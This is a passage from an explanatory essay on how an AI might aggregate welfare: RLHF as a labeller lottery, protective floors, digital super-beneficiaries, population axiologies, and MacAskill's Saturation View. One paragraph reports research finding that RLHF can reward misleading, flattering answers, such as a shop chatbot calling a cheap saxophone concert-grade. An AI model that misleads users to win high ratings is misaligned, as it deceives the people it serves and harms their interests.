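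The same mathematics applies to ordinary RLHF. Suppose the AI chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, instead of always giving the higher-scoring one, and meets the same mix of questions as in training. Its effect on everyone's welfare is then the same as if it picked a random labeller for each question and copied their choice. If nobody ever chose by mistake, the square would have music on one evening in 1,001. People would also have no reason to lie, since only the direction of their preference would count, but when choices are noisy, they can gain by exaggerating.

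Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on four sets of real choices. The table compares the random-labeller lottery with an AI that maximises average welfare.

| Data | What people chose between | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost by the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients who need a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Two chatbot answers | 60 points | 26.0% |
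| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 41 points | 41.8% |

The lottery loses less when people agree more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good and disagreed about how much those features mattered. In the other two datasets, people often wanted opposite things.

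The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. RLHF, the lottery and even the AI that maximised average welfare all left some of them worse off than coin tosses would have. Floors removed these harms, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of this fall came from protecting a few people with unusual preferences. Leaving one of them out of the data would have made everyone else better off, as one would expect of a rule that protects someone like the saxophonist.

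How well a floor protects each person depends on how accurately that person's preferences are estimated. The fitted preferences predicted about 88% of people's other choices in the kidney data but only 60% in the Moral Machine data, where random guessing would get 50%. When Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's chatbot comparisons in half, the two halves gave rather different estimates of who was harming whom, with a correlation of 0.39. Floors for large groups might be more reliable, because errors about individuals partly cancel out. Allowing for more complicated preferences made little difference, lowering welfare by at most 4% in any of the four datasets. The designer must still choose the floors, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should have that power.

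### Whether the scores measure welfare

In all these results, "welfare" means a number used to explain people's choices between options. These choices are elicited preferences, which needn't be about the chooser's own life. In the kidney and trolley data, people judged what should happen to strangers. In the kidney example, the floor protects Omar's opinion about who should get a kidney, even if he doesn't need one himself.

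The strength of a preference is also hard to interpret. When a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to each person's choices separately, people who choose more consistently get larger weights. They may care more, or they may just be more careful or less tired. An AI that adds up these weights could give a decisive person more influence than a hesitant one who has much more to lose.

Another problem is that people who rate an answer immediately are partly predicting how well it will serve them, and the AI can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF can therefore reward misleading answers, much as thumbs-up ratings rewarded flattery. For example, a customer who hasn't yet played a cheap saxophone might give a shop's chatbot a high rating for saying it is good enough for concerts. *RLHS* proposes simulating what happens next and collecting the rating afterwards. In its experiments,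 this produced models that served users' underlying interests better than training on immediate feedback did.

The impact method could also use the signals that hedonists or objective-list theorists prefer, if developers had them. A floor would then protect something closer to each person's welfare. But to collect these signals, developers would have to follow the people whose lives the AI affects, who are often not the people comparing its answers.

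## Minds that gain more from resources than humans do

Humans are roughly alike in how much they can gain from a meal, a warm room or an evening of music. In 1974 Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than the people making it lose. An AI that maximised total welfare would have to give the monster everything, including what people need to stay alive. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human one, but thought that a large enough population could have a similar effect.

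In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that engineers might build a utility monster, a being that gains much more well-being from resources than humans do. They assume that suitably designed computer minds could be conscious and could matter morally at least as much as humans. They call a utility monster a "super-beneficiary" because "monster" could cause offence. A "super-patient" is a being with higher moral status than a human, so its headache would matter more than a human's even if it hurt no more.

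They describe nine routes to superhuman welfare, which depend on different theories of what welfare is.

| Route | How it could work | Theory of welfare it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A computer can copy a mature mind almost at once. | Any |
| Low cost of living | The energy that supports one human for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. | Any |
| Speed | Fast hardware might fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. | Any, if time counts as the mind experiences it |
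| More time spent happy | Designers could leave out boredom and tolerance, which wear down human pleasures. | Hedonism |
| More intense pleasure | Designers could create bliss beyond anything a human brain can produce. | Hedonism |
| Cheap preferences | A mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist. | Preference theory |
| Strong preferences | A mind might want things more strongly than any human does. | Preference theory, with a way to compare strengths |
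| Objective goods | A mind might pursue vast projects without tiring, or keep up more and deeper friendships. | Objective-list theory |
| Size | Much smaller or much larger minds might produce more welfare for their cost. | Any, if welfare and cost grow at different rates |

Evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. The designer of a new mind could correct this imbalance by making its pleasures more intense.

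Some of the routes are less convincing than others. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for the research group Arb Research, doubts that the greatest possible pleasure differs between conscious minds. It also suggests that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. A hedonist could welcome that, but an objective-list theorist who thinks a good life needs a balance of goods could not. Strong preferences are the weakest route, because measuring everyone's preferences on a scale with the same range rules them out.

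Needing fewer resources to live looks like the best way for digital minds to gain more from resources than humans do, since it doesn't depend on any particular theory of welfare. If the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. But these figures are only illustrative, and the critique points out that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds would need fewer resources.

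### One huge claim or many ordinary ones

The critique's main objection is that copying doesn't belong on the list, because making a billion copies of a mind doesn't make any of them better at turning resources into welfare. If each copy gains only as much as a human would from the same resources, none is a super-beneficiary, even though their combined claims are enormous.

The distinction matters because the two cases call for different protections. Suppose a single digital mind would gain 50,000 units of welfare from the power supply that keeps a town alive, and each resident would lose 60 by dying. The ratio is the same as between the saxophonist's gain and a neighbour's loss, so under the plain sum it takes 834 residents to outweigh the mind. The rules that protected the saxophonist from the crowd favour the mind here. If an AI compares claims one at a time, or discards any claim less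 than a tenth as strong as the strongest opposing one, it gives the mind the power supply however many residents would die.

Voorhoeve's own test for discarding claims gives a better result. Few people think you must die so that a stranger can enjoy even enormous bliss. Each resident's claim therefore stays relevant, and 834 of them are enough. Giving priority to the worse off also helps the residents if the mind is already very well off.

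The single mind could be replaced by 1,000 digital minds that would each lose 60 if the power went to the town. None of them has a stronger claim than a resident or is better off than one, so these protections no longer help the residents. If the town has 100 residents, the sum favours the digital minds by 60,000 to 6,000. Scanlon's view also favours them, because he lets the larger group prevail when individual claims are equal.

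Experts seem to think that large numbers of digital minds are a likelier problem than individual minds with far more capacity for welfare than humans. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people working on digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects. The median forecast was that digital minds' combined capacity for welfare could match that of a billion humans within five years of the first one. Participants also estimated what share of all digital welfare would, ten years after the first digital mind, belong to minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was 0%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23.1%. Sceptics saw little commercial reason to build such minds, and some doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power.

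These forecasts are guesses about beings that may never exist, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) sets aside the question of consciousness and counts systems with outward traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence. He thinks there could be hundreds of millions of these by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. We can infer little about welfare from this count, because the systems might not feel anything.

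### How much humans would have to give up

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources once super-beneficiaries exist.

| Policy | Humans' share | Super-beneficiaries' share | Judged by total welfare | Judged by what is good for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Far below B | Best |
| B | 0% | 100% | Best | Worst |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as B | Perhaps 90% or more as good as A |

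Policy C reduces total welfare very little because the super-beneficiaries lose only one ten-thousandth of their resources. If their welfare is proportional to their resources, they lose the same fraction of their welfare. Humans do well because an economy of digital minds could be so rich that a tiny share of it would be more than humans have now.

The 90% is much less certain and, according to the critique, nobody has spelled out the reasoning behind it. One way to get it is to assume that human welfare has a ceiling of 100 and that today's resources get people halfway there. Suppose welfare follows the formula 100 × *r*/(*r* + 1), where *r* is the amount of resources as a multiple of today's. If the digital economy has 90,000 times today's resources and the human population stays the same, policy C gives humans nine times what they have now. Their welfare is then 90, compared with just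 under 100 if they had all the resources.

Without a ceiling, policy C looks worse for humans. If every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of welfare, the 0.01% share would improve on today's welfare by less than a fifth as much as policy A would, compared with about four-fifths as much under the ceiling. Bostrom himself has suggested elsewhere that future humans might find new ways to live much better that take a lot of resources.

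The conflict remains even if we reject utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone the same basic income. If digital minds qualify and multiply quickly, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. The critique replies that governments can fairly pay more to people with greater needs, as they do with disability benefits. That justifies a larger payment for each human, but the government still has to fund it. If supporting a human for a month costs as much as running a digital mind for ten years, the government has to explain to the digital minds why it spent the money on the human.

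Humans would also need some assurance that a much larger and faster population would keep to the deal. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating mostly digital minds that want to keep it. Many people would object to designing a child's preferences this way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave their child's preferences to nature. That is a fair reply, but it would also excuse designing minds that are happy to serve.

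### Whether more minds make a world better

Super-beneficiaries don't exist yet, so people could also decide not to create them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued for this on the ground that, once such beings existed, their claims would override ours. To weigh that against the good lives they would have, an AI needs a population axiology, a theory of which populations are better when their size and members can vary. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, sets out the main candidates:

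- The total view multiplies the number of people by their average welfare.
- The average view looks only at average welfare.
- The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up, so a new life improves the world only if it is better than that level.

The table applies them to three worlds, with a critical level of 5. The totals are in billions.

| World | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view |
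|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 billion humans at 90 | 900 | 90 | 10 × 85 = 850 |
| Z: 1,000 billion people at 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 × −4 = −4,000 |
| M: the humans of A, plus 1,000 billion digital minds at 6 | 6,900 | 6.8 | 850 + 1,000 = 1,850 |

The total view ranks the worlds M, Z, A. The average view ranks them A, M, Z, and the critical-level view ranks them M, A, Z.

The total view ranks Z above A, which leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) gives his original version: for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Minds that are easy to copy could make such a population possible.

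Defenders of the total view reply that everyone accepts some trade-off between the number of lives and their quality. In an example that *Population Ethics* gives, almost everyone would prefer our world of about eight billion people to a world with a single, slightly happier inhabitant. Some also argue that the Repugnant Conclusion seems repugnant only because our intuitions about it are unreliable.

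The other views have problems at least as bad. Suppose 100 people have a welfare of 90, and an AI must add either one person in misery at −10 or 100 people with good lives at 50. Adding the miserable person lowers the average to 89, while adding the happy people lowers it to 70, so the average view favors adding the miserable person. The critical-level view has the same problem when the 100 added lives are worse but still worth living. If the critical level is 5, adding the miserable person counts as a loss of 15, while adding 100 people at 4 counts as a loss of 100.

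Many people are inclined to say that creating happy people makes the world neither better nor worse, but this view is difficult to state consistently. If adding someone at welfare level 5 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person at level 100, then the two results must be equally good, but the second is obviously better. If worlds with different populations can't be compared at all, then a future of bliss is no better than a future of torment when different people live in each. Greaves reports several proofs, each showing that no theory can meet all the conditions on some list of attractive ones, so choosing a theory seems to mean deciding which intuition to give up.

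### Whether to replace humanity

On the total view, it would be better to replace all humans with minds that gain more welfare from the same resources, which is a more alarming consequence than the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare. Replacing a human at 60 with ten minds at 6,000 adds 59,940 to the total and raises the average. Giving priority to the worse off doesn't prevent this, because under the square-root rule the sum still rises from √60 ≈ 7.7 to 10 × √6,000 ≈ 775. Each later replacement counts as an improvement for the same reason, until no humans are left.

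Group prioritarianism, a response from 2024, gives priority to worse-off groups rather than individuals. In one version, an AI takes the square root of humans' total welfare and the square root of super-beneficiaries' total welfare, then adds the two. If super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the division that maximizes this sum gives humans 1/1,001 of the resources, or about 0.1%. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, the human share is about 0.01%, the same as in policy C. On this view, replacing the last humans makes the world worse, because a small loss to a group with very little counts for more than a large gain to a group with a great deal.

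But the human share depends heavily on the curve. With logarithms instead of square roots, humans get half of all resources, and the view gives no basis for choosing between them. The share also depends on how individuals are grouped. If fast digital minds and blissful ones count as separate groups, the logarithmic rule cuts the human share from a half to a third. If every individual is a separate group, the view becomes ordinary priority for the worse off again, and the replacements go ahead.

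The view also treats worlds with different groups as incomparable, so that people can't improve the world just by dividing it into new groups. It therefore gives no reason to create super-beneficiaries, but it doesn't imply that creating them would be a mistake either. It works best as a rule for sharing with super-beneficiaries who already exist. Even then, a convenient result isn't enough to justify the idea that humanity as a group has a claim beyond the claims of individual humans.

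### Whether a new satisfied preference adds anything

Suppose a developer creates a million minds, each with a single preference, of strength 10, that at least fourteen stars exist. A total preference view adds up satisfied preferences and subtracts frustrated ones, so it implies that the world improves by 10 million. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) holds that creating these minds adds nothing, because having a satisfied preference is no better than not having the preference. He asks whether we would do Kate a favour by painting a tree red and giving her a pill that makes her want it to be red.

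In *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, Ajantaival (2023) quotes a similar idea from Peter Singer, who once compared creating a preference to entering a debt in a ledger, and satisfying it to merely cancelling the debt.

The obvious objection to Fehige's view is that it makes almost every life a loss. Suppose someone has 100 equally strong preferences, of which 99 come true. The life scores 99 − 1 = 98 on the total preference view but −1 on Fehige's, which implies that it would have been better for this person never to have existed. Ajantaival replies that a life can still be worth living and protecting for what it does for others, and that an early death can frustrate the preferences of the person who dies. Those are good reasons not to kill anyone, but they don't make it easier to believe that a nearly perfect life is worse than none.

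A preference theorist could try to count only sensible preferences, which would exclude the one about the stars. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues that desires like that one are a problem for desire theories in general. But this restriction wouldn't stop a determined developer. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could have ordinary preferences for love, knowledge and achievement, and that virtual reality could satisfy close equivalents of these with few resources.

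Hedonists and objective-list theorists face the same choice between counting goods as well as bads and counting only bads.

| Theory | If goods and bads both count | If only bads count |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | A new blissful mind adds its pleasure. A mind that is glad about the stars but feels nothing adds zero. | Neither mind adds anything. |
| Preference theory | Both minds add something if they get what they want. | Neither adds anything, and any frustrated wish is a loss. |
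| Objective-list theory | A mind with friends and knowledge adds a lot. A mind that only wants stars adds almost nothing. | Ignorance and loneliness make the star-lover's life worse than no life. |

The hedonist version in the last column has old roots in Epicurean and Buddhist thought. One form of it, Lukas Gloor's "tranquilism", treats an experience as bad for someone only if they crave a change in it, so dreamless sleep is as good as bliss. Ajantaival supports such views partly by introspection, saying that many people who examine their pleasures closely find no true opposite of suffering. Others who do the same find that they simply enjoy them, so introspection won't settle the matter. A stronger argument is that adding enough pleasure to a life of unbearable agony doesn't obviously make it a good one. But one can accept this and still think that pleasure is sometimes worth creating.

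### Who is counted

All of these calculations depend on a prior choice of which beings to count. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) discusses proposals for an AI to learn its values from society instead of from its designers. He argues that the designers must first decide whose values to include ("standing"), how to identify those values, and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because its answer would depend on whom it consulted. American women, for instance, got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

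Leaving out children would exclude about a quarter of humanity. Leaving out future people could exclude nearly everyone who will ever live, and an AI can't ask them what they want. It can't ask cows either, so somebody would have to speak for them. Baum gives the everyday example of a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to go, saving them time while its pollution affects everyone else.

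Baum is writing about whose ethical views count. An AI that maximises welfare needn't consult anyone's ethical views, but somebody still has to decide whether cows, future people and digital minds have welfare that counts. The AI could start with a provisional list and revise it, which seems wise, although whoever writes the first list also decides who takes part in revising it.

Digital minds make the choice harder because they are easy to copy. If there were ten of them for every human and each had a vote, they would hold ten of every eleven votes. Baum compares denying them a vote for that reason to apartheid, in which a white minority disenfranchised a black majority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind that copies itself might have to share one vote with its copies, as we would probably require of humans if they could do the same. That would stop anyone from winning elections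 by making copies, but it is harder to justify once the copies lead different lives.

It isn't clear how many minds a running AI system contains. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen instances of the AI model Claude are one agent or seventeen. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats each running instance as a separate subject. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses other candidates, including the underlying model, the hardware, and a conversation that several models take turns continuing. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), researchers at Anthropic have proposed giving moral consideration to the character that the model plays. If a million instances play the same character, an AI adding up welfare could count them as one being or as a million.

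## What each theory recommends for the long-run future

People who agree on which minds to count can still want very different futures for them. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, explains why theories of welfare that mostly agree today may disagree about the long-run future. Money, schooling and medicine help people according to almost any theory, but only because of what humans are like and how they live now. A civilisation that could design minds might build some that feel bliss without knowing anything or anyone, and others that get everything they want without enjoying it.

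### Why a pleasant future could fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, science keeps advancing, bargaining has replaced war, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this future, which most people would gladly accept, could still miss most of the value that humanity could have achieved.

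Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future with gambles. Extinction counts as 0, and a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, counts as 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two. Anyone who scores common-sense utopia below 0.5 must therefore prefer the coin toss, with its 50% chance of extinction, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious.

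One argument about the long-run future is that a single mistake could destroy most of its value without making anyone in it unhappy. People might stay in one solar system when they could have settled billions of galaxies, or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. They might own digital minds as property, or give them so many votes that human values disappear. Which of these counts as a mistake depends on the moral view, so no choice is safe under every view.

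Forethought's essay uses a toy model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors. Suppose there are five, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74, but its value is only 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.07. A future that scores 0.9 on all five is worth 0.59. If the scores are random, the average value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. The model shows how one flaw could matter so much, but it assumes that goods can't make up for each other. If they can, so that a future's value is closer to its average score, common-sense utopia does much better.

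The size of the universe makes it harder to achieve most of the possible value. Humanity could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to resources, as it does on the total view, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what was possible.

Putting a ceiling on value doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the ceiling is 1, a common-sense utopia around one star scores 0.5, and misery is scored separately, with a floor of −1. A civilisation around 10²² stars then scores almost 1 for its good lives, but a single star's worth of misery subtracts 0.5, leaving it just short of half the achievable value. Subtracting misery from happiness before applying the ceiling would be more forgiving. But when vast amounts of happiness and misery nearly cancel out, adding the happiness of one small utopia could move a future from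 no better than extinction to nearly ideal.

These arguments show that impartial theories set a standard that is hard to meet. But they give the inhabitants of common-sense utopia much less reason to complain, since most of the missing value would have gone to beings who never existed. Someone who thinks morality is mainly about answering people's claims could call common-sense utopia a success.

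### Bliss without lives

According to hedonism, the best future contains as much pleasure as the available resources can produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. A hedonist could regard a universe of artists and scholars as a tremendous waste of resources that might have run these machines. An objective-list theorist could regard a universe full of the machines as almost worthless.

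*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* describes how little a future under their control might resemble a happy life. A computer could simulate the moment when someone proposes marriage and hears "yes" on a loop, which would probably take far less computation than simulating the whole relationship each time. Simulating people who know one another could also take a lot of computation. If a thousand people all know one another, each needs a mental picture of 999 others, or 999,000 in total. A thousand castaways on separate islands need to picture only trees and rocks, so the same computer might support many more of them. The most efficient way to produce pleasure might be to simulate a butterfly's delight in a marigold over and over.

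A hedonist could reply that pleasure may require consciousness, and that consciousness may require memory, plans and something like a life. The essay answers that this makes the value of lives depend on a guess about how consciousness works. Similarly, someone who would stop caring about economic output if it no longer made people better off never cared about output for its own sake. This argument works against anyone who is relieved to hear that pleasure might need a life, but not against hedonists who accept the butterflies, whose position the essay simply dismisses as absurd.

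In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Nick Bostrom says that raw pleasure may be the most important single thing in a good future, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they could sample what advanced technology would offer. Forethought's essay cites a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the best possible experiences are far better than ordinary happiness, a hedonist would find it hard to settle for a future in which people are only ordinarily happy.

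A hedonist would give no special weight to a person's attachment to a particular pleasure. If the energy for one evening of saxophone could run a thousand loops of experience, each as pleasant as the evening, a hedonist would run the loops. The saxophonist's disappointment would count against this only as one more unpleasant experience, and it would disappear if the saxophonist came to enjoy something that takes less energy.

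### Satisfied wishes

For a preference theorist who counts new satisfied preferences as improvements, the best future might be full of minds that want very little. *Why I Hope* points out that a mind sophisticated enough to have preferences may want to go on existing, so switching it off would frustrate that preference. But a developer could design minds that have no preference about being switched off. People might also redesign themselves and their children to be delighted with circumstances that Moorhouse and MacAskill would call tragically mediocre, and then no one would object to those circumstances.

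If creating new satisfied preferences adds no value, as Fehige argues, the best future looks more like a common-sense utopia. Those who exist get what they want, and nobody has to fill galaxies with new beings for those beings' sake.

Even unlimited wealth can't satisfy every preference. In the podcast, Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. However much the economy grows, they can't both have it. The saxophonist's wish is easier to satisfy. On a preference theory, a loop of bliss wouldn't satisfy it, and a simulated square with simulated passers-by would do so only if the saxophonist doesn't care whether anyone is really listening. The wish therefore keeps its weight for as long as the saxophonist has it, but if the theory also counts new preferences, those of enough easily pleased minds could outweigh it when resources are allocated.

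### When nothing needs doing

An objective-list theorist wants a future rich in friendship, knowledge, beauty and achievement. Advanced technology could make most of these abundant, but achievement may be harder to attain once machines do everything better than people. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about this problem.

Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, says Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which machines do all the paid work, from "deep redundancy", in which even self-improvement needs no effort. For example, tiny robots could exercise your body while you sleep, and an AI could write a new language into your brain. Bostrom calls such a world "post-instrumental", because nobody in it has to do one thing to get another. In the interview, he compares the chores and needs of ordinary life to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together, and wonders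 what would give people's lives structure without them.

The Independent reports that Bostrom calls his answers "five rings of defence" against futility. They start with pleasure and add other goods. People could take pleasure in beauty or truth rather than simply feeling good. They could also adopt "artificial purposes", as golfers do. Golfers don't need the ball to be in the hole and could carry it there, but the rule that they must use a club gives them something to do. Other people can supply purposes that feel less made up. If your friend wants you to write their wedding speech yourself, no machine can do it for you. Bostrom also expects people to notice quieter values, such as honouring ancestors or keeping up a tradition, that today's emergencies distract them from.

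Scott Alexander doubts some of this in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Deep Utopia*. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows exactly how much a given person could lift. If a genetic test and a perfect training plan predicted the answer years in advance, whoever skipped the fewest sessions would win. Alexander also finds some of the invented purposes gimmicky, such as one person promising to be sad unless another climbs Everest. He prefers a suggestion Bostrom makes almost in passing, of zones without the technology, where climbers who fall really die.

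The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life aims at the good in a way that produces some of it. If machines make all human effort redundant, nobody can live such a life. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Hammerton thinks Bostrom makes this plausible but never works out how to weigh meaning against pleasure, which is necessary to judge whether the pleasures of deep utopia make up for what it lacks.

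Small attachments keep their value fairly well in the long-run future. Alexander quotes Bostrom's remark that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one from a century earlier. People can go on enjoying tea even if they run out of profound truths to discover. The saxophonist could likewise go on enjoying music, and could refuse to have the skill copied into their brain so that learning it remains an achievement. An objective-list theorist can count that as a real achievement if difficulty matters in itself, but not if achievements have to be useful.

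### The same best life, over and over

Whichever theory of welfare is true, one kind of life will probably produce more welfare per unit of resources than any other. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, MacAskill argues that nearly every population axiology then recommends making copies of that life and little else. He calls this the monoculture problem.

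He compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety, vast numbers of people lead very good lives that differ enormously, and some of the lives are slightly better than others. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill finds Variety better, but two widely accepted principles imply that it is worse:

- **Pareto.** If the same people exist in two worlds, and the first is better for at least one of them and worse for none, the first world is better.
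- **Anonymity.** If two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety contains only a diver at 98, a sculptor at 99 and a saxophonist at 100.

1. Raise the diver and the sculptor to 100, but let them go on diving and sculpting. By Pareto, this world is better than Variety.
2. Now compare it with a world of three identical saxophonists at 100. Both worlds have three people at 100, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
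3. The three saxophonists are therefore better than Variety.

The total, average and critical-level views all imply this result. Egalitarianism also supports it, since nobody in Homogeneity is worse off than anyone else. The result has no practical importance while nobody can copy people, but digital minds would be easy to copy.

The proof compares levels of welfare but doesn't show that copies could reach them. On hedonism they could, since a copied brain state feels the same. A reader who commented on MacAskill's *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* pointed out that objective-list theories may differ. If friendship is good for people, and friendship with your own clone is worth less, three identical saxophonists might fare badly. A planner could still copy whole communities, such as an improved Earth, but the reader found that far less troubling than endless copies of one person.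 So the problem is most severe for hedonists.

MacAskill thinks a preference for Variety remains even after allowing for its usefulness in learning and exploring, and as a hedge when nobody is sure what is valuable. Michelangelo's *David* seems to have added a value that its thousandth replica doesn't, and perhaps experiences are similar. He also thinks most people who could live for an extraordinarily long time would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repeats of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored.

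### How the Saturation View works

MacAskill's proposal gives less value to an experience when many similar ones exist. An AI would apply it in four steps:

1. Arrange every possible type of experience on a map, with similar types close together, like hues on a colour wheel. How good an experience is for the one who has it is not part of its type.
2. Let each good experience add "intensity" to its own point on the map and to points nearby, in proportion to its welfare.
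3. Convert the intensity at each point into "illumination", using a function that is concave and bounded. Concave means that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Bounded means that no amount of intensity can exceed a fixed ceiling.
4. Add up the illumination over the whole map, do the same separately for suffering, and subtract the second total from the first.

The draft illustrates this with a three-by-three map. The eight outer cells are for strongly good or bad experiences, and the middle cell is for experiences that are barely good or bad. The welfare from an experience in an outer cell is split equally among that cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally, so an experience in a corner contributes to four cells and one in the middle of a side contributes to six. The function is x/(x + 1), so an intensity of 1 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.75 and 99 becomes 0.99.

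Suppose a world has 96 units of welfare, all from one type of experience in the middle of one side of the grid. Six cells get 16 units each, so the world's value is 6 × 16/17 ≈ 5.65. More copies of the experience can bring the value closer to 6 but never up to it, because each of these cells contributes less than 1 and the other three contribute nothing.

Now divide the same 96 units equally among the eight outer types, so that each type has 12. A corner cell gets 3 from its own type and 2 from each of the two types beside it, which makes 7. The same method gives 12 for each side cell and 20 for the middle. The world's value is

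4 × 7/8 + 4 × 12/13 + 20/21 ≈ 8.14

and it approaches 9 as welfare increases.

| Total welfare | Value if all of it comes from one type | Value if eight types share it equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 96 | 5.65 | 8.14 |
| 9,600 | 5.996 | 8.99 |

A varied world with 96 units therefore ranks above a uniform world with a hundred times as much happiness, but variety hardly matters when there is little welfare of any kind.

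MacAskill wants the real map to have at least trillions of trillions of cells, each of which fills up very slowly. The view would then give nearly the same answers as the total view in a world of ordinary size. He stresses in his replies that two identical minds in bliss are much better than one. But if the rest of the map represents AI-like or alien forms of life, a common-sense utopia containing only human-like lives, however joyful and diverse, could leave most of the map empty and so fall short again.

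A ceiling of 9 on the value of any future also means that a guaranteed future worth 6 beats any gamble that has less than a two-thirds chance of success and otherwise produces nothing. On the total view, a big enough prize would justify the gamble even if the chance of success were tiny. Barely good experiences can add value only in the middle cell, so their total value stays below 1 however many there are, which blocks the Repugnant Conclusion.

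Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's forum summary of *The Saturation View* (2026), calls this last restriction an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might be as varied as wonderful ones. MacAskill replies in the draft that some experiences, such as creative insight, can't be barely good. He also acknowledges that he designed the structure to give plausible results. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises the map for being calibrated to its makers' moral intuitions.

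### Victims, aliens and people who like repetition

Additional suffering also counts for less when the map already contains similar suffering. Suppose, for simplicity, that each experience affects only its own cell. One unit of torment in an empty cell lowers the world's value by 0.5. If the cell already holds 99 units of similar torment, one more lowers the world's value by about 0.0001, roughly 5,000 times less. Tobias Häberli, another commenter, objects that torture is no less bad for the victim because others have suffered similarly. The view can also imply that adding an enormous amount of familiar suffering, together with one barely good life, is better than doing nothing.

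MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view. He replies that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get has a similar problem once it weighs outcomes by their probability. Without a limit, a tiny chance of a vast number of barely bad lives could outweigh near-certain bliss across a billion billion galaxies. He would therefore keep the limit but set it so low that suffering counts for less only in worlds with astronomical numbers of near-copies. This makes the problem rare but doesn't answer Häberli's objection that other people's pain is the wrong kind of reason to discount anyone's.

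MacAskill weakly feels that a hell with many kinds of torture would be worse than one with a single kind. The commenter JKM doesn't share this intuition and just wants less suffering. MacAskill suggests that a version of the view could treat all suffering as one type. This would remove the concern for variety in torture, but any suffering anywhere could then reduce the weight of any other suffering.

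Distant beings cause a related difficulty for the Saturation View. If aliens in another galaxy have already had countless experiences like yours, your happiness adds less to the value of the universe, and you could never find out whether they had. Theorists usually count such dependence against a view. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, object to a different theory because it makes the value of adding a life depend on "intuitively irrelevant lives". Tarsney also worked with MacAskill on the Saturation View.

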